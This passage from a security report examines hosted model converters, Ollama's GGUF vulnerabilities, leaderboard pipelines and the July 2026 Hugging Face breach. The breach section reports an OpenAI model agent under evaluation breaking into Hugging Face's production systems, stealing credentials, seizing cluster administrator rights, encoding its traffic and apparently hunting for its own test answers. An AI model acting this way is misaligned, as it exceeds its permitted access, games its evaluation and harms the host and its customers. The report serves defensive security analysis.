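Moving the token to a separate process would have protected it only if the converter couldn't read that process's memory or settings, which in practice requires another container or at least another user account. The separate process would also have to take the name of the target repository from the user's original request. If it accepted a name from the converter, hostile code could still send an official-looking pull request to any repository.

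A fresh container for each job would have confined an attacker's changes to their own conversion, but it wouldn't have protected the bot's token. The first malicious job could read the token, and a stolen token keeps working until someone revokes it.

Blocking the container's access to servers other than the hub would have given only limited protection. The converter has to connect to the hub, where the bot's token can be used, so an attacker's code could have opened malicious pull requests from inside the container.

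Hugging Face therefore made the right change first. If the other two changes had also been in place, a file that got past the loader could have corrupted its own conversion but could not have reached the bot's token or anyone else's model.

### GGUF and other hosted converters

ggml-org's hosted GGUF converter, *gguf-my-repo*, repeats part of this pattern. An earlier file list for the Space shows a commit that lets users sign in with their own Hugging Face accounts. This suggests that the Space acts with the permissions of whoever requested the conversion, whereas the Safetensors service relies on one bot that can open pull requests everywhere. If so, an attacker would gain less from a single job, but if several users' jobs shared a process, hostile code could keep running and capture the next user's credentials.

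The maintainers' commits on the problem include "Better isolation + various improvements" and a later one, marked urgent, that updates dependencies with known vulnerabilities. The commit titles don't show whether each job gets a fresh container or where the credentials are kept. Restricted loading wouldn't remove every risk here, since a malformed file might still trigger a memory bug during quantization.

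Attackers can also use code that comes with a model. Hugging Face staff made a commit titled "Verify trust_remote_code in tokenizer" to mlx-community's *mlx-my-repo*, a copy of the GGUF Space adapted for Apple's MLX framework. (A tokenizer splits text into the units a model processes.) Loading the weights carefully doesn't protect a converter that turns on the remote-code option for an untrusted repository. Copying a Space also makes maintenance harder, because a fix to the original doesn't automatically reach the copies.

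Conversion code can also have flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a function in the transformers library that didn't properly check user-supplied text before using it to execute Python code. An attacker could exploit this by getting someone to convert a malicious checkpoint for SEW, a speech model. Hugging Face's hosted Safetensors converter doesn't call this function, but any service that did would need more protection than a restricted pickle loader.

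Independent developers also run converters, and some require more access than Hugging Face's does. earthndusk's *SDXL Model Converter*, for image-generation models, accepts older checkpoint files and requires a token with write access for uploads to the hub. An attacker who ran code in such a service and captured a user's token could change that user's models directly, without a pull request for anyone to review.

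tensorvizion's *Universal Model Weight Converter* accepts pickle checkpoints and warns users to upload only files they trust. This may help someone who is about to convert a stranger's model, but it does nothing to protect the server from a user who made the malicious file.

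## Ollama's model-creation endpoint

Ollama runs as a small web server that can create a new model from an uploaded file on request. In February 2026, Dor Attias and Ofek Itach of the data-security company Cyera reported that a malformed GGUF file could make the server copy its own memory into the new model. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes the flaw, now CVE-2026-7482, in detail. Unlike the pickle that HiddenLayer sent to Hugging Face's converter, the file contains no code, and the attacker never runs anything on the server.

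### What the server does with the file

The user uploads a file, then sends a second request that names the file and the model to build from it. Ollama works out the format from the file's extension or, if there isn't one, from its first few bytes. If the file is GGUF, Ollama then parses it into an internal structure. Each tensor has a name, a shape, a precision and an offset, which is the position where its data begins.

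The server does not need to convert the weights if the user wants them as they are. When a user asks for a quantization format that differs from the file's current one, Ollama converts the numbers in each tensor, one tensor at a time, and writes the results to a new GGUF file.

Ollama first converts each number to F32, a format that uses four bytes per number, and then converts the F32 version to the requested format. The bug was in the first step. With ten other formats, going through F32 takes 20 conversion routines (one to F32 and one from it for each format), while converting directly between every pair would take 90.

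### A shape that doesn't fit the data

Ollama multiplied a tensor's dimensions to calculate how many numbers to convert, so a 3 × 3 × 3 tensor had 27. The shape comes from the file, and versions before 0.17.1 didn't check it against the amount of data in the file.

Suppose a 12,000-byte file contains one tensor, which starts at byte 2,000 and fills the remaining 10,000 bytes. At two bytes per number, there is room for 5,000 numbers. But the shape recorded in the file is 1,000 × 500, or 500,000 numbers, which would take 1,000,000 bytes.

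The converter reads 1,000,000 bytes from the start of the 10,000-byte buffer. Only the first 10,000 bytes are the tensor, and the other 990,000 come from whatever lies next to it on the heap, the area of memory where a running program keeps much of its working data. Since F32 doubles the size of each number, the new model contains 2,000,000 bytes of supposed weights, of which 1,980,000 come from memory unrelated to the upload.

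The fix adds two checks, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), a copy of the official vulnerability record. The first tests whether the tensor fits inside the file:

offset + (number of elements × bytes per element) ≤ file size

In the example, the left side is 2,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,002,000, far more than 12,000, so the server rejects the file. With the correct shape of 5,000 numbers, the left side is exactly 12,000 and the file passes. The second check, just before the conversion, compares the actual length of the data with the length the shape implies (here 10,000 bytes against 1,000,000). It would catch the mismatch even if another code path skipped the first check.

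If the dimensions are large enough, their product can exceed the largest number a variable can hold and wrap round to a small one, which would pass this kind of check. A careful parser has to test for this well-known problem as well.

### Why a memory-safe language didn't help

Ollama's server is written in Go, which normally prevents out-of-bounds reads. A Go program handles a stretch of memory as a slice, which carries its own length. Reading past the end of the slice stops the program with an error called a panic. A bug like this one should therefore have caused a crash at worst.

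But Go also has a package called `unsafe`, which lets programmers access memory directly, without those protections. *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), from the CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that handles vulnerability reports, describes how Ollama used it. Ollama called a function that builds a slice from a starting address and a length. The programmer has to make sure the length is right, but Ollama took it from the element count in the file, so Go could only check reads against a false length. For two-byte numbers, Ollama passed an address and a count to a conversion routine in GGML, the library underneath llama.cpp. Go's checks don't apply in GGML.

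According to Cyera, this was the only place where Ollama used Go's `unsafe` package, so searching the code for that word would have led a reviewer directly to the right function.

The bug's age is less clear. The vulnerability records list every version before 0.17.1 as affected, but Ollama's *Commit graph*, a log of changes to the code, shows that the developers only moved quantization to its present mixture of Go and GGML in May 2025, so earlier versions may not have had this exact flaw. Running one would still be risky, because the Go package site pkg.go.dev (2026) lists several other vulnerabilities in Ollama, including another out-of-bounds read.

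### How the attacker gets the data out

For its demonstration, Cyera set up a server on which three people were chatting with Llama 3.1. The extracted file contained users' prompts, system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) and environment variables, where administrators often store passwords and API keys. Cyera notes that engineers also connect coding agents such as Claude Code to Ollama. The output of an agent's tools then passes through the server too, and may include source code or customer files.

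Cyera writes that an attacker could extract the process's entire heap, but the demonstration doesn't show this. Its file declared a million elements, which is two to four megabytes, and a single read returns only what follows the buffer in memory at that moment. An attacker could repeat the attack to collect more. Reading too far past the buffer could also crash the server, and the official record rates the threat to availability as high.

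Two ordinary features made the stolen data usable. The first was the choice of a wider target format, because converting to one loses no data. Most quantization discards precision and would have made a leaked password unreadable.

The second was Ollama's push feature, which uploads a model to a registry (a server that stores models for others to download). Ollama took the destination from the model's name and didn't limit it to registries the owner trusted, so an attacker could make the server send the new model, including the leaked memory, to the attacker's own machine. The attack took three requests, to upload, create and push, and none required a password. Without the push feature, the leaked data would have stayed in a file on the victim's disk, and the attacker would have needed another way to fetch it.

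Many hosted converters don't need a push feature to have this problem, because they exist to return the output. If the quantizer behind a service like gguf-my-repo had a similar bug, the attacker would receive other people's data in the converted file. No source here reports such a bug in gguf-my-repo. Someone who used an old version of Ollama to quantize a stranger's malformed file, and then shared the result, might also have unintentionally published part of their own server's memory.

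### Two CVE numbers for one flaw

CERT/CC published its note on 22 April 2026 as CVE-2026-5757. The note credits a different researcher, Jeremy Brown, who found the bug with AI assistance. CERT/CC says that it notified Ollama on 9 February but couldn't reach the company, and that no patch was available. Anyone who read this alongside Cyera's report in May could reasonably have concluded that Ollama had a second, unpatched leak.

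The two CVE records almost certainly describe the same flaw, though this match rests on their descriptions because none of the records mentions the other number. In both accounts, Ollama didn't compare an element count with the data, a slice or read ran past the buffer during quantization, and a push took the result off the server. CERT/CC asked for a check of the tensor metadata against the actual size of the data, and version 0.17.1 added one. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5757* (2026) lists only version 0.13.5 as affected, and OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) includes that version in its list.

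CERT/CC calls the flaw a "read/write" vulnerability and warns of possible full system compromise, and the CVE Program's record adds "use after free", a different type of memory bug. But the three causes CERT/CC gives all involve reading memory and sending it out, and neither record explains how an attacker could write to memory. If Brown did find a separate way to do that, the public descriptions don't include it or confirm that 0.17.1 would fix it.

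The severity scores also differ, at 9.1 for CVE-2026-7482 and 7.5 for CVE-2026-5757 on the same scale. Both scores give the leak the highest rating for confidentiality, but the higher one also counts the chance of a crash, so the difference doesn't point to two bugs.

### When the fix shipped

The reported release dates for version 0.17.1 differ by more than two months. NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, gives 25 February, while trackr.live's *Bleeding Llama* gives 1 May.

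The February date is right, or at most two days off. Ollama's log shows the fix going into the code late on 24 February, which was already 25 February in Europe. The download mirror HagiCode's *ollama* (2026) dates version 0.17.4 to 27 February, and 0.17.1 must have come out before that. The mistaken date may come from Cyera's timeline, which gives 1 May as the day the CVE was published. (The official record has 4 May. Cyera's timeline also includes an entry for 29 February 2026, a day that didn't exist, so its dates need some care.)

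The patch had been available for about eight weeks when CERT/CC wrote that there wasn't one. Ollama had done little to advertise it. The code change was titled "ensure tensor size is valid", and the release notes for 0.17.1, reproduced in Iron Bank's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, list new model support and better memory use but no security fix. Cyera had warned Ollama in February that people wouldn't know the update was urgent. Ollama asked Cyera's researchers to request a CVE number themselves. They applied on 2 March to MITRE, which runs the CVE system. After eight weeks without a result, they went to another organisation, Echo, which assigned one.

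For roughly ten weeks, anyone who studied Ollama's code changes could have worked out the flaw, while most administrators had no sign that they needed to update. The Iron Bank page is a request to update a software package from Ollama 0.12.11 directly to 0.24.0, so the package was still on a vulnerable version long after the fix.

The databases haven't fully cleared this up. The machine-readable version of CERT/CC's note lists a single revision, dated 22 April 2026, and includes the statement that no patch is available. OSV's *GO-2026-5748* (2026), an entry for Go developers published in July, gives the right fixed version but mentions only a possible crash, not the leak. An administrator who relied on that entry alone might well have put off the update.

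### A file under one kilobyte that crashes the server

A third vulnerability, CVE-2026-65315, became public on 21 July 2026. It is another case of Ollama trusting numbers in a GGUF file, but here the numbers control how much memory the server reserves. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65315* (2026), these numbers include string lengths, the number of tensor dimensions and the number of items in a metadata list.

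A 500-byte file might, for instance, give a string's length as 500 billion bytes. The server tries to reserve that much memory before reading the string, and fails. It could prevent this by first checking that the stated length doesn't exceed the number of bytes left in the file. The Safetensors library guards against the same danger by limiting the size of its header.

These files crash the whole Ollama process, ending every conversation on it. Web servers often have code that stops an error in one request from affecting the others, but it can't contain the errors here. Running out of memory is a fatal error in Go, which a program can't catch, and INCIBE notes that the other type of error these files cause also gets past Ollama's recovery code. An attacker can trigger the crash by uploading a file or by having the server pull a model from a registry. The crash gives the attacker no information,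 but they can repeat it as soon as the server restarts.

| | CVE-2026-7482 | CVE-2026-5757 | CVE-2026-65315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public record** | 4 May 2026 | 22 April 2026 (CERT/CC) | 21 July 2026 |
| **Unchecked number** | Elements in a tensor | Elements in a tensor | Lengths and counts in the metadata |
| **Effect** | Leaks memory, may crash | Leaks memory | Crashes the server |
| **Fixed in** | 0.17.1 | Almost certainly 0.17.1 | No fixed version named |

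It is unclear whether Ollama has fixed CVE-2026-65315. INCIBE's description identifies the affected code by a commit and gives no fixed version. Ollama was at version 0.40.17 on 21 November 2026, and the notes from late October onwards in Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) don't mention a repair. This is weak evidence that the flaw remains, since the notes for 0.17.1 omitted a critical fix. Until Ollama or a vulnerability database names a fixed version, administrators should assume that the crash is still possible.

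### From a local program to a service

Ollama may not belong with model hubs and cloud platforms, because its developers built it for people running models on their own machines. If only one person uses it on a laptop and it accepts connections only from that laptop, its lack of a password matters little, because an attacker who could send it requests would usually have access to the laptop already.

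Cyera is most worried about companies that share an Ollama server as an internal assistant, such as a business with more than 10,000 employees. Everyone's prompts pass through one process, and any of those employees can upload a file to it. In effect, the company is running a multi-tenant service on software that doesn't distinguish between tenants. Ollama has also been moving toward shared use. Its 2026 releases connect it to coding agents and messaging apps, and the November notes describe serving several requests at once on Apple computers.

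Other owners have put their servers on the open internet. Cyera puts the number of these servers at about 300,000, but doesn't explain where the number comes from in either its technical report or its shorter advisory. The advisory recommends that owners look for their exposed servers with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, so Cyera may have used a similar scan. The figure is best read as the number of servers that strangers could reach. It doesn't show how many were still running a version older than 0.17.1 in May, or how many had anything worth stealing. It presumably also leaves out company servers that only employees can reach, where the most sensitive conversations may be.

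The sources disagree about why so many servers are exposed. Cyera writes that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default, which would make every careless installation reachable. According to the official record, Ollama by default accepts connections only from the same machine, but owners commonly change this through a documented setting. The installation method might explain the difference, because software in a container often has to listen on all interfaces to be reachable from outside it.

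There is no public evidence that anyone has used the leak in a real attack. On 7 November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-5757* (2026) listed it as not known to be exploited, with no exploit code in two major public collections. Attacks could have gone unnoticed, since each of the three requests is one a legitimate user might send, and few owners of a home or office server would be watching for them. Cyera advises anyone whose server was reachable from the internet to replace the passwords and keys stored on it.

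### What passwords and separate processes would change

The mitigation suggested in the official record is to put Ollama behind a proxy, a server that checks each request first, and require a login to create or push models. This would protect most of the 300,000 exposed servers against all three CVEs if the proxy also required a login for uploads and pulls. It takes little work, and server owners can do it without waiting for Ollama to change anything.

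It does much less for a company with a shared assistant, where the attacker may be an employee with a valid login or someone who has stolen one. Giving users different permissions helps in that case. Most employees only need to chat, and if only a few administrators can create, pull and push models, an ordinary account can't reach the faulty code.

The record's other suggestion is to restrict the server's outbound connections. This would not prevent the crash, but it would stop a push to a machine on the internet. An employee might still be able to push to a computer inside the company's network.

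Running a separate copy of the server for each user would limit what the bug can read, because an operating system normally stops one process from reading another's memory. A malformed file would then return only that user's prompts. It would still return the environment variables, so the administrator would have to keep shared keys out of every copy's environment. The main objection is the amount of memory this takes. Inkling 2 Mini, a fairly small model, takes about 20 GB, so ten people with a copy each would need about 200 GB unless their processes could share the weights.

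A less resource-intensive option is to keep the chat server shared and run only model creation in a separate, short-lived process for each file. That process would need the uploaded file and somewhere to write the result, but not prompts or keys. If a false tensor shape caused a read beyond the file's data, it would expose very little of value. If the process had its own memory limit, a file that exhausted it would end only that conversion, and other users' chats would keep running.

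## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers

The files in this case were datasets, but the case is relevant here because Hugging Face's servers opened them automatically, just as its scanners and converters open strangers' model files. Some were in HDF5, a format older Keras models also use, so a service that loads those models has reason to check how its own reader would handle these files.

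OpenAI says the intruder, which Hugging Face calls "the agent", was a set of OpenAI models under evaluation, mainly an unreleased research model working alongside GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agent took from 9 to 13 July 2026. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the agent entered Hugging Face's production systems only on 11 July, and that the company later corrected its own wording to about two and a half days inside its infrastructure. The agent took 4,914 of the actions on 9 and 10 July, while it was still preparing elsewhere, according to daily totals in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the technology company noze. The count excludes any actions Hugging Face couldn't recover, since much of the evidence came from logs on an outside server that the agent had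 taken over.

### A dataset that pointed at the server's own files

Hugging Face's workers process uploaded datasets so that its dataset server can search them and return their contents on request. Both flaws were in the part of the worker that loads a dataset using a configuration that the uploader writes.

The agent first used HDF5's external storage, which lets a file point to data kept in another file. The executive director of The HDF Group, which develops the format, says the agent uploaded valid HDF5 files that pointed to files on the processing server (Heber, 2026). The worker returned the contents of those server files, including the worker's own environment settings and source code, through Hugging Face's API.

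The worker was allowed to read its own settings and code, and the HDF5 library behaved as documented. Reading files this way did not corrupt memory or violate any permissions. For an attacker, it was in some ways better than Ollama's leak, because the agent could choose a file by name and read it with little risk of a crash.

noze describes this step a little differently, with the configuration pointing directly at local files. Hugging Face's own summary, quoted by Schneier on Security, attributes the read to HDF5's external storage. Heber's account agrees, so that version has better support.

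### A configuration field that ran as code

The other flaw involved Jinja2, a Python tool for filling in templates. A developer might write a letter with a gap for the customer's name, and Jinja2 would insert each name. The gaps can also hold expressions, which Jinja2 evaluates, and in Python even a short expression can reach functions that run commands. Using Jinja2 is reasonably safe as long as the developer writes the template and strangers supply only the names. Hugging Face's loader took the template from the uploader's configuration, so it evaluated any expressions the uploader had put there.

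The configuration of a large dataset can legitimately use one template to stand for the addresses of hundreds of numbered files. But a stranger may have written the configuration, and this flaw let that stranger run any Python code inside a production pod.

The agent used the HDF5 read first. The source code it obtained would have shown how the loader handled its configuration, which may be how the agent found the template flaw.

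In its first public account, on 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that a malicious dataset had abused "two code-execution paths": a loader that ran code from the dataset's repository, and the template flaw. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the company's technical timeline published on 27 July, replaces the remote-code loader with the HDF5 read. The later account is the better one to follow because the company wrote it after reconstructing the agent's actions from logs.

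If the first account is right, refusing to run code from dataset repositories would have closed one of the two routes. If the second is right, it would probably have closed neither, because the agent needed only a valid data file and a field of text. A pickle scanner would have found nothing in the file or the text.

### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face had some isolation in place. The list of permitted web addresses that Elastic describes initially kept the agent from reaching the cloud metadata service, but it covered only the addresses that the dataset software itself fetched. Once the agent was running its own code in the pod, that code could contact the metadata service directly. noze reports that Hugging Face blocked pods from reaching the service only after the incident. A block in the network would have stopped both the dataset software and the agent's code from reaching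 it.

The pod was a weak barrier because Hugging Face had put secrets and tokens in its environment settings, as it had in the Safetensors converter's. The agent could therefore collect credentials without leaving the container or even running code. A dataset worker needs some way to fetch uploads and save results, but a token that works for a few minutes and covers one dataset would be enough. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes Hugging Face listing "overly broad access, and long-lived credentials" among the weaknesses.

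The metadata service returned credentials belonging to the node, the machine on which the pod ran. The agent used them to pose as the node and request new tokens from Kubernetes. By 19:53 UTC on 11 July, it had created a privileged pod with access to the node's whole file system, which gave it full control of the node. It then built up a group of self-restarting pods across eleven nodes.

The agent requested a privileged pod, which Kubernetes allows because some maintenance tools need them, and the cluster accepted the request. This wasn't a container escape in the sense of exploiting a flaw in the kernel or the container software. noze notes that the agent moved through the system by using identities, not by exploiting further bugs. Running the worker in a microVM wouldn't have changed much if the agent could still have reached the same credentials from inside it.

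At 22:43, less than three hours after the privileged pod appeared, the agent used a stolen credential that gave it administrator rights in several of Hugging Face's clusters, although breaking into one shouldn't open the others. The credential belonged to a connector that the clusters shared. A setup mistake had put the connector's account in `system:masters`, a Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. noze thinks this line of configuration helped the agent more at that moment than every previously unknown flaw it had exploited.

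The agent also found a key for signing identity tokens among a cluster's secrets, and from then on it could issue valid tokens to itself. It used a key for the company's private network to connect a compromised node at 21:23, and the next day it reached 181 devices on that network. It took over a GitHub app, an automated account for working with source code, which gave it write access to Hugging Face's code. It opened a pull request to test how the build system would respond.

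Controls on outbound traffic failed for much the same reason they would have in the Safetensors converter. The agent had no server of its own and communicated through public websites used to share text and files or record web requests. When a block stopped its direct traffic, it relayed the traffic through a Space that forwarded requests for anyone. It also hid data in datasets on the hub and collected it from outside. The worker needs its connection to the hub, but a narrower rule could let it read only the dataset it is processing and write only to one results folder.

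### What the agent reached

Hugging Face found that the agent had accessed customer content in five datasets. The published extracts differ slightly on what these contained. The extract that skybrian reproduces describes them as solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of AI systems' hacking ability. The extract from Schneier on Security has the safer wording, that their names and files only "suggest a connection" to those tests.

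The agent also read the dataset server's internal database. According to noze, the only customer records it saw there were operational data about search queries, and network logs rule out bulk copying. Hugging Face found no changes to other customers' models, datasets or Spaces. Its source code review found no unauthorised commits, and its published packages matched their expected fingerprints.

The small number of datasets is probably due more to the agent's goal than to Hugging Face's isolation. The company believes the agent was looking for the answers to its own test. An intruder looking for private models or customers' tokens could have started from the same administrator rights in several clusters. Dubach warns against treating the five datasets as the full extent of the breach.

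These findings come mostly from Hugging Face itself. The company said on 16 July that it was working with outside forensic specialists, but noze, writing after the timeline appeared, still listed independent confirmation as an open question. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has also published a post-mortem. According to the security-training organisation SANS, the post-mortem drew on a 23 July briefing that nearly 700 security chiefs attended. Hugging Face's response team worked on the post-mortem, so it isn't an independent check.

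### What Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face listed its changes in its 16 July disclosure. The table also includes noze's report that the company blocked the metadata service and Heber's report that it changed how the workers handle external references in HDF5 files. Admission controls are rules, such as a ban on privileged pods, that Kubernetes applies to each request to create or change something.

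| Change | Effect on an attack like this one | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Closing both flaws in the dataset loader | Prevents the entry | Flaws that nobody has found yet |
| Blocking pods from the metadata service | Prevents the agent from posing as the node by this route | Secrets in the pod's environment |
| Stricter admission controls | Could prevent the privileged pod | Stolen credentials that work without a new pod |
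| Revoking and replacing credentials | Ends access with stolen keys, but only after the theft | New keys with the same broad rights |
| Rebuilding compromised nodes | Removes what the agent left behind | The way in |
| Alerts that page someone within minutes | Shortens the attack | Damage done before anyone responds |

Fixing the loader's flaws would have stopped the agent at the start, but the company could fix only the flaws it knew about. The agent found two ways through the same loader within days, so there could well be a third. Blocking access to the metadata service is more robust because it works no matter which flaw lets an attacker run code in the pod. The agent would then have needed another route to the node. The tokens in the environment might have provided one, but it is hard to say without knowing what they allowed.

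The timing suggests that stricter admission controls would also have helped. The agent created its privileged pod almost three hours before it used the administrator credential, so it apparently didn't yet have the full administrator rights that usually let someone switch such controls off.

The agent had encoded its traffic, which made it harder for Hugging Face to identify the stolen credentials it needed to replace. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the company eventually recovered. To find the rest, it had to work out and reverse the encoding. If it had replaced only the secrets found by the plain search, the other three quarters would still have worked. Hugging Face also began replacing secrets more widely as a precaution, which makes sense when the list of stolen ones may be incomplete.

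Hugging Face rebuilt around a third of its infrastructure, well beyond the affected workers, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which reports on the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem. The agent had scattered code from hacking exercises across the servers, and Hugging Face's team had trouble distinguishing it from genuine rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. When in doubt, they rebuilt the system from a clean image. Cleaning up after a hostile file is much easier if the worker is disposable and has no useful credentials, because the service can just delete the worker.

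In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face didn't mention removing secrets from the workers' environment or reducing the shared connector's rights, though it may have included these changes under "additional guardrails". If it made neither change, another flaw that let attackers read local files would again expose working tokens, and the connector's new credential would be as powerful as the stolen one.

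### Making HDF5 safer to accept

Hugging Face fixed the HDF5 problem in its own software, without changes to the HDF5 library. Heber stresses that external storage behaved as designed and that HDF5 ran none of the attacker's code. The HDF Group has an interest in making this point, but Hugging Face's account supports it. Heber concedes that "working as designed" doesn't settle the matter, because the format's designers and the services that accept strangers' files had assumed different things about what a file may do.

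Heber advises services to reject external storage unless they need it, and to run HDF5 readers with as few file permissions as possible. Restricting permissions wouldn't have been enough here. A process can normally read its own environment variables even if it can open few other files, so secrets have to be kept out of those variables.

Rejecting external storage does not address several related features. An HDF5 file can also link to objects in other files, build a "virtual" dataset from several files, or depend on plugins, which are extra code that the reader loads. Heber recommends the same caution with all of these. A tool that inspects uploads should list such references without following them, because the attack may depend on the tool following them.

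The HDF Group is now using the breach as a case study in a security project funded by the US National Science Foundation. Heber argues for a special profile for untrusted files, in which the library would refuse access to outside resources by default. Currently, every service that accepts HDF5 has to find the features that allow such access on its own, and Hugging Face missed one even though it routinely processes untrusted files. A separate profile makes sense because changing the default for everyone would disrupt laboratories that rely on external storage. However, it would protect only the services whose developers know to turn it on.

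### Was Hugging Face prepared?

noze's main criticism is that ordinary configuration mistakes turned a compromised worker into a serious breach. It points to the connector with administrator rights, the signing key in the cluster's secrets, and the private-network key that the agent found in a place where it could run code. It adds that many other companies have similar weaknesses. The open metadata service is harder to excuse, because Wiz's researchers had reached one from a Hugging Face pod in 2024, although in a different product.

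Hugging Face doesn't dispute that the weaknesses were ordinary, and in the passage that skybrian reproduces, it accepts that a capable human attacker could have found them. Its defence is that the agent tried thousands of things, most of which failed, and returned repeatedly to earlier leads, which made the few steps that worked hard to pick out. The company concludes that attacks at this speed make ordinary weaknesses "more expensive for defenders".

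This is a fair explanation for slow detection, but it doesn't explain why a worker that opened strangers' files could reach the metadata service, or why a shared connector had unlimited rights. If anything, it is a reason to fix such mistakes sooner, because an attacker who can try thousands of routes in a weekend will probably find one that was left open.

The company was also unprepared for the investigation. It first sent the attack logs to commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

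According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack, but the company didn't connect them or raise their priority in time. The agent entered on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut off its access on the Monday. The company's promise that a serious alert will now reach someone within minutes on "any day of the week" suggests that it couldn't rely on this before.

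## Leaderboards and evaluation pipelines that run submitted models

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on the same tests. Many leaderboards use an evaluation pipeline that downloads each submitted model, loads it, runs it on the tests and publishes a score. The pipeline usually needs GPUs, the processors that run most large models, which the operator may borrow from a cluster that other teams also use. Loading a stranger's model is as risky here as in a converter, and the pipeline may also hold test answers that entrants aren't supposed to see.

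An operator could avoid the risk by letting people report their own scores, but those scores might not be comparable. According to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, two programs for running MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, gave Meta's language model LLaMA 65B about 64 percent, and a third gave it 49 percent. An operator who runs every model with the same program avoids this problem.

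### What a hostile submission could gain

Code that runs in the pipeline can search for credentials, as HiddenLayer's code could in the converter. It can also search for hidden test answers, which may be more useful to an entrant. Many evaluation programs load the model and mark its answers in the same process, so hostile code could read the answer key. The attacker could then train a harmless-looking model on the answers and submit it, and the operator would have to replace the whole test. Hugging Face believes the agent behind the July 2026 intrusion was also looking for test answers.

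Falsifying a score is easier, because the code only has to change the model's answers or the final number before the pipeline saves them. It doesn't have to send anything out, so blocking the worker's network access doesn't prevent this.

Some competitions accept unpublished models. If their evaluation workers share storage, or one worker handles several submissions without a reset, hostile code in one submission could copy another entrant's weights.

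Programming tests add a danger unrelated to file formats. The pipeline marks each answer by running the program the model wrote. An attacker could train a model to answer certain questions with a malicious program, then store the model as a valid Safetensors file. A scanner would find no code in the file, because the model wouldn't write the program until the test.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard's submission rules

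Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard evaluated more than 11,000 models from 2023 onwards, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page. The leaderboard was a wrapper around the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source testing program from EleutherAI. It ran on spare capacity in Hugging Face's compute cluster, stored the results in a dataset on the hub, and displayed them in a Space.

The leaderboard's main safety rule barred models that needed remote code. It accepted only models that a stable release of the transformers library already supported, to protect "the safety and stability of code executed on our cluster", as Hugging Face's *FAQ* puts it. An earlier version of the *FAQ* says the staff didn't want to run "just any kind of code". The submission form checked submissions against this rule by trying to load the model's configuration with remote code switched off. If that failed, the user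 got a refusal like the one CombinHorizon quotes in *Model cannot be submitted to the LLM-V2 leaderboard*.

This was an easy way to get code reviewed, since the library's maintainers had to accept an architecture before the cluster would run it. But new architectures had to wait. In *Allow submitting models with remote code*, a contributor proposed a change to let in models based on Falcon, which needed remote code at the time. The contributor expected these models to take the top places. A staff member declined because the team would have had to read the source code of every new model by hand. The contributor then suggested a sandbox, but the proposal went no further.

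Other users in that thread asked how the original Falcon models got onto the leaderboard, and nobody explained. The rule covered only automatic submission, so staff may have checked Falcon's code and run it themselves.

At least one other leaderboard was less strict. CombinHorizon mentions that the model Hugging Face had refused scored very well for its size on a Portuguese leaderboard. The operator of that leaderboard apparently ran the model and so accepted the risk that Hugging Face had avoided.

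The rule on file formats was looser, at least for a while. In *"Unknown model size" when submitting model*, alvations asked why the form had rejected an older Google model. Staff replied that the leaderboard read a model's size from its Safetensors file or, as a last resort, from its name, and that Safetensors was also safer than pickle. The form might therefore have accepted a repository with only pickle files if the repository's name included the model's size. However, one published version of the submission code returns an error if it can't find the size in Safetensors metadata.

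At least one model in another format got into the queue. In *My submission has failed*, MaziyarPanahi asked about a model that worked elsewhere. Staff explained that the leaderboard had misjudged its weights and given the job too little memory, and they asked for a Safetensors version. In *Model Evals Failed*, a user guessed that two other models had failed because they were `.bin` files, the usual extension for PyTorch's pickles. The job that ran out of memory may well have started to load the weights, in which case the cluster had opened an untrusted pickle. Memory planning seems to have motivated the format rule at least as much as security did.

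Hugging Face also published the username behind each submission. This probably discouraged spam, but it is weak protection against an attacker who can open a new account.

Neither FAQ describes what separated one evaluation from another on the cluster, or which credentials the workers held. The contributor who suggested a sandbox also noted that the evaluation code didn't seem to be public. Outsiders could therefore see which models the leaderboard accepted, but not what a hostile file could have accessed on the cluster.

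### Settings in the evaluation harness

lm-evaluation-harness' *Evaluation Config* lists two settings that allow code execution, both off by default. `trust_remote_code` covers code that comes with datasets as well as models, and `confirm_run_unsafe_code` covers tests that execute arbitrary Python, such as programming tests. An operator can turn on either setting in a configuration file as well as on the command line, so it makes sense to check a borrowed configuration file before using it.

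The first setting works only if the transformers library enforces it. *CVE-2026-5241*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw that bypassed the setting and lists "model evaluation workers" among the exposed systems.

According to lm-evaluation-harness' *CLI Reference*, the harness reads a Hugging Face token from its environment to open private models and datasets, and it can upload results to the hub. If an operator uses both features, the process that loads the submitted model also holds a token, probably with write access. Hugging Face's Safetensors converter had the same weakness. An attacker with a token for the results dataset could change every model's score, although the dataset's version history would show the edits.

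The second setting posed less risk to the Open LLM Leaderboard. From June 2024 it used six tests, including MMLU-Pro and the science test GPQA, none of which involved running code written by the model. Its questions were also public, so there was little point in stealing the answers. Some people still trained models on them, perhaps by accident, and Hugging Face let users flag suspected cases.

### The TrojAI test server

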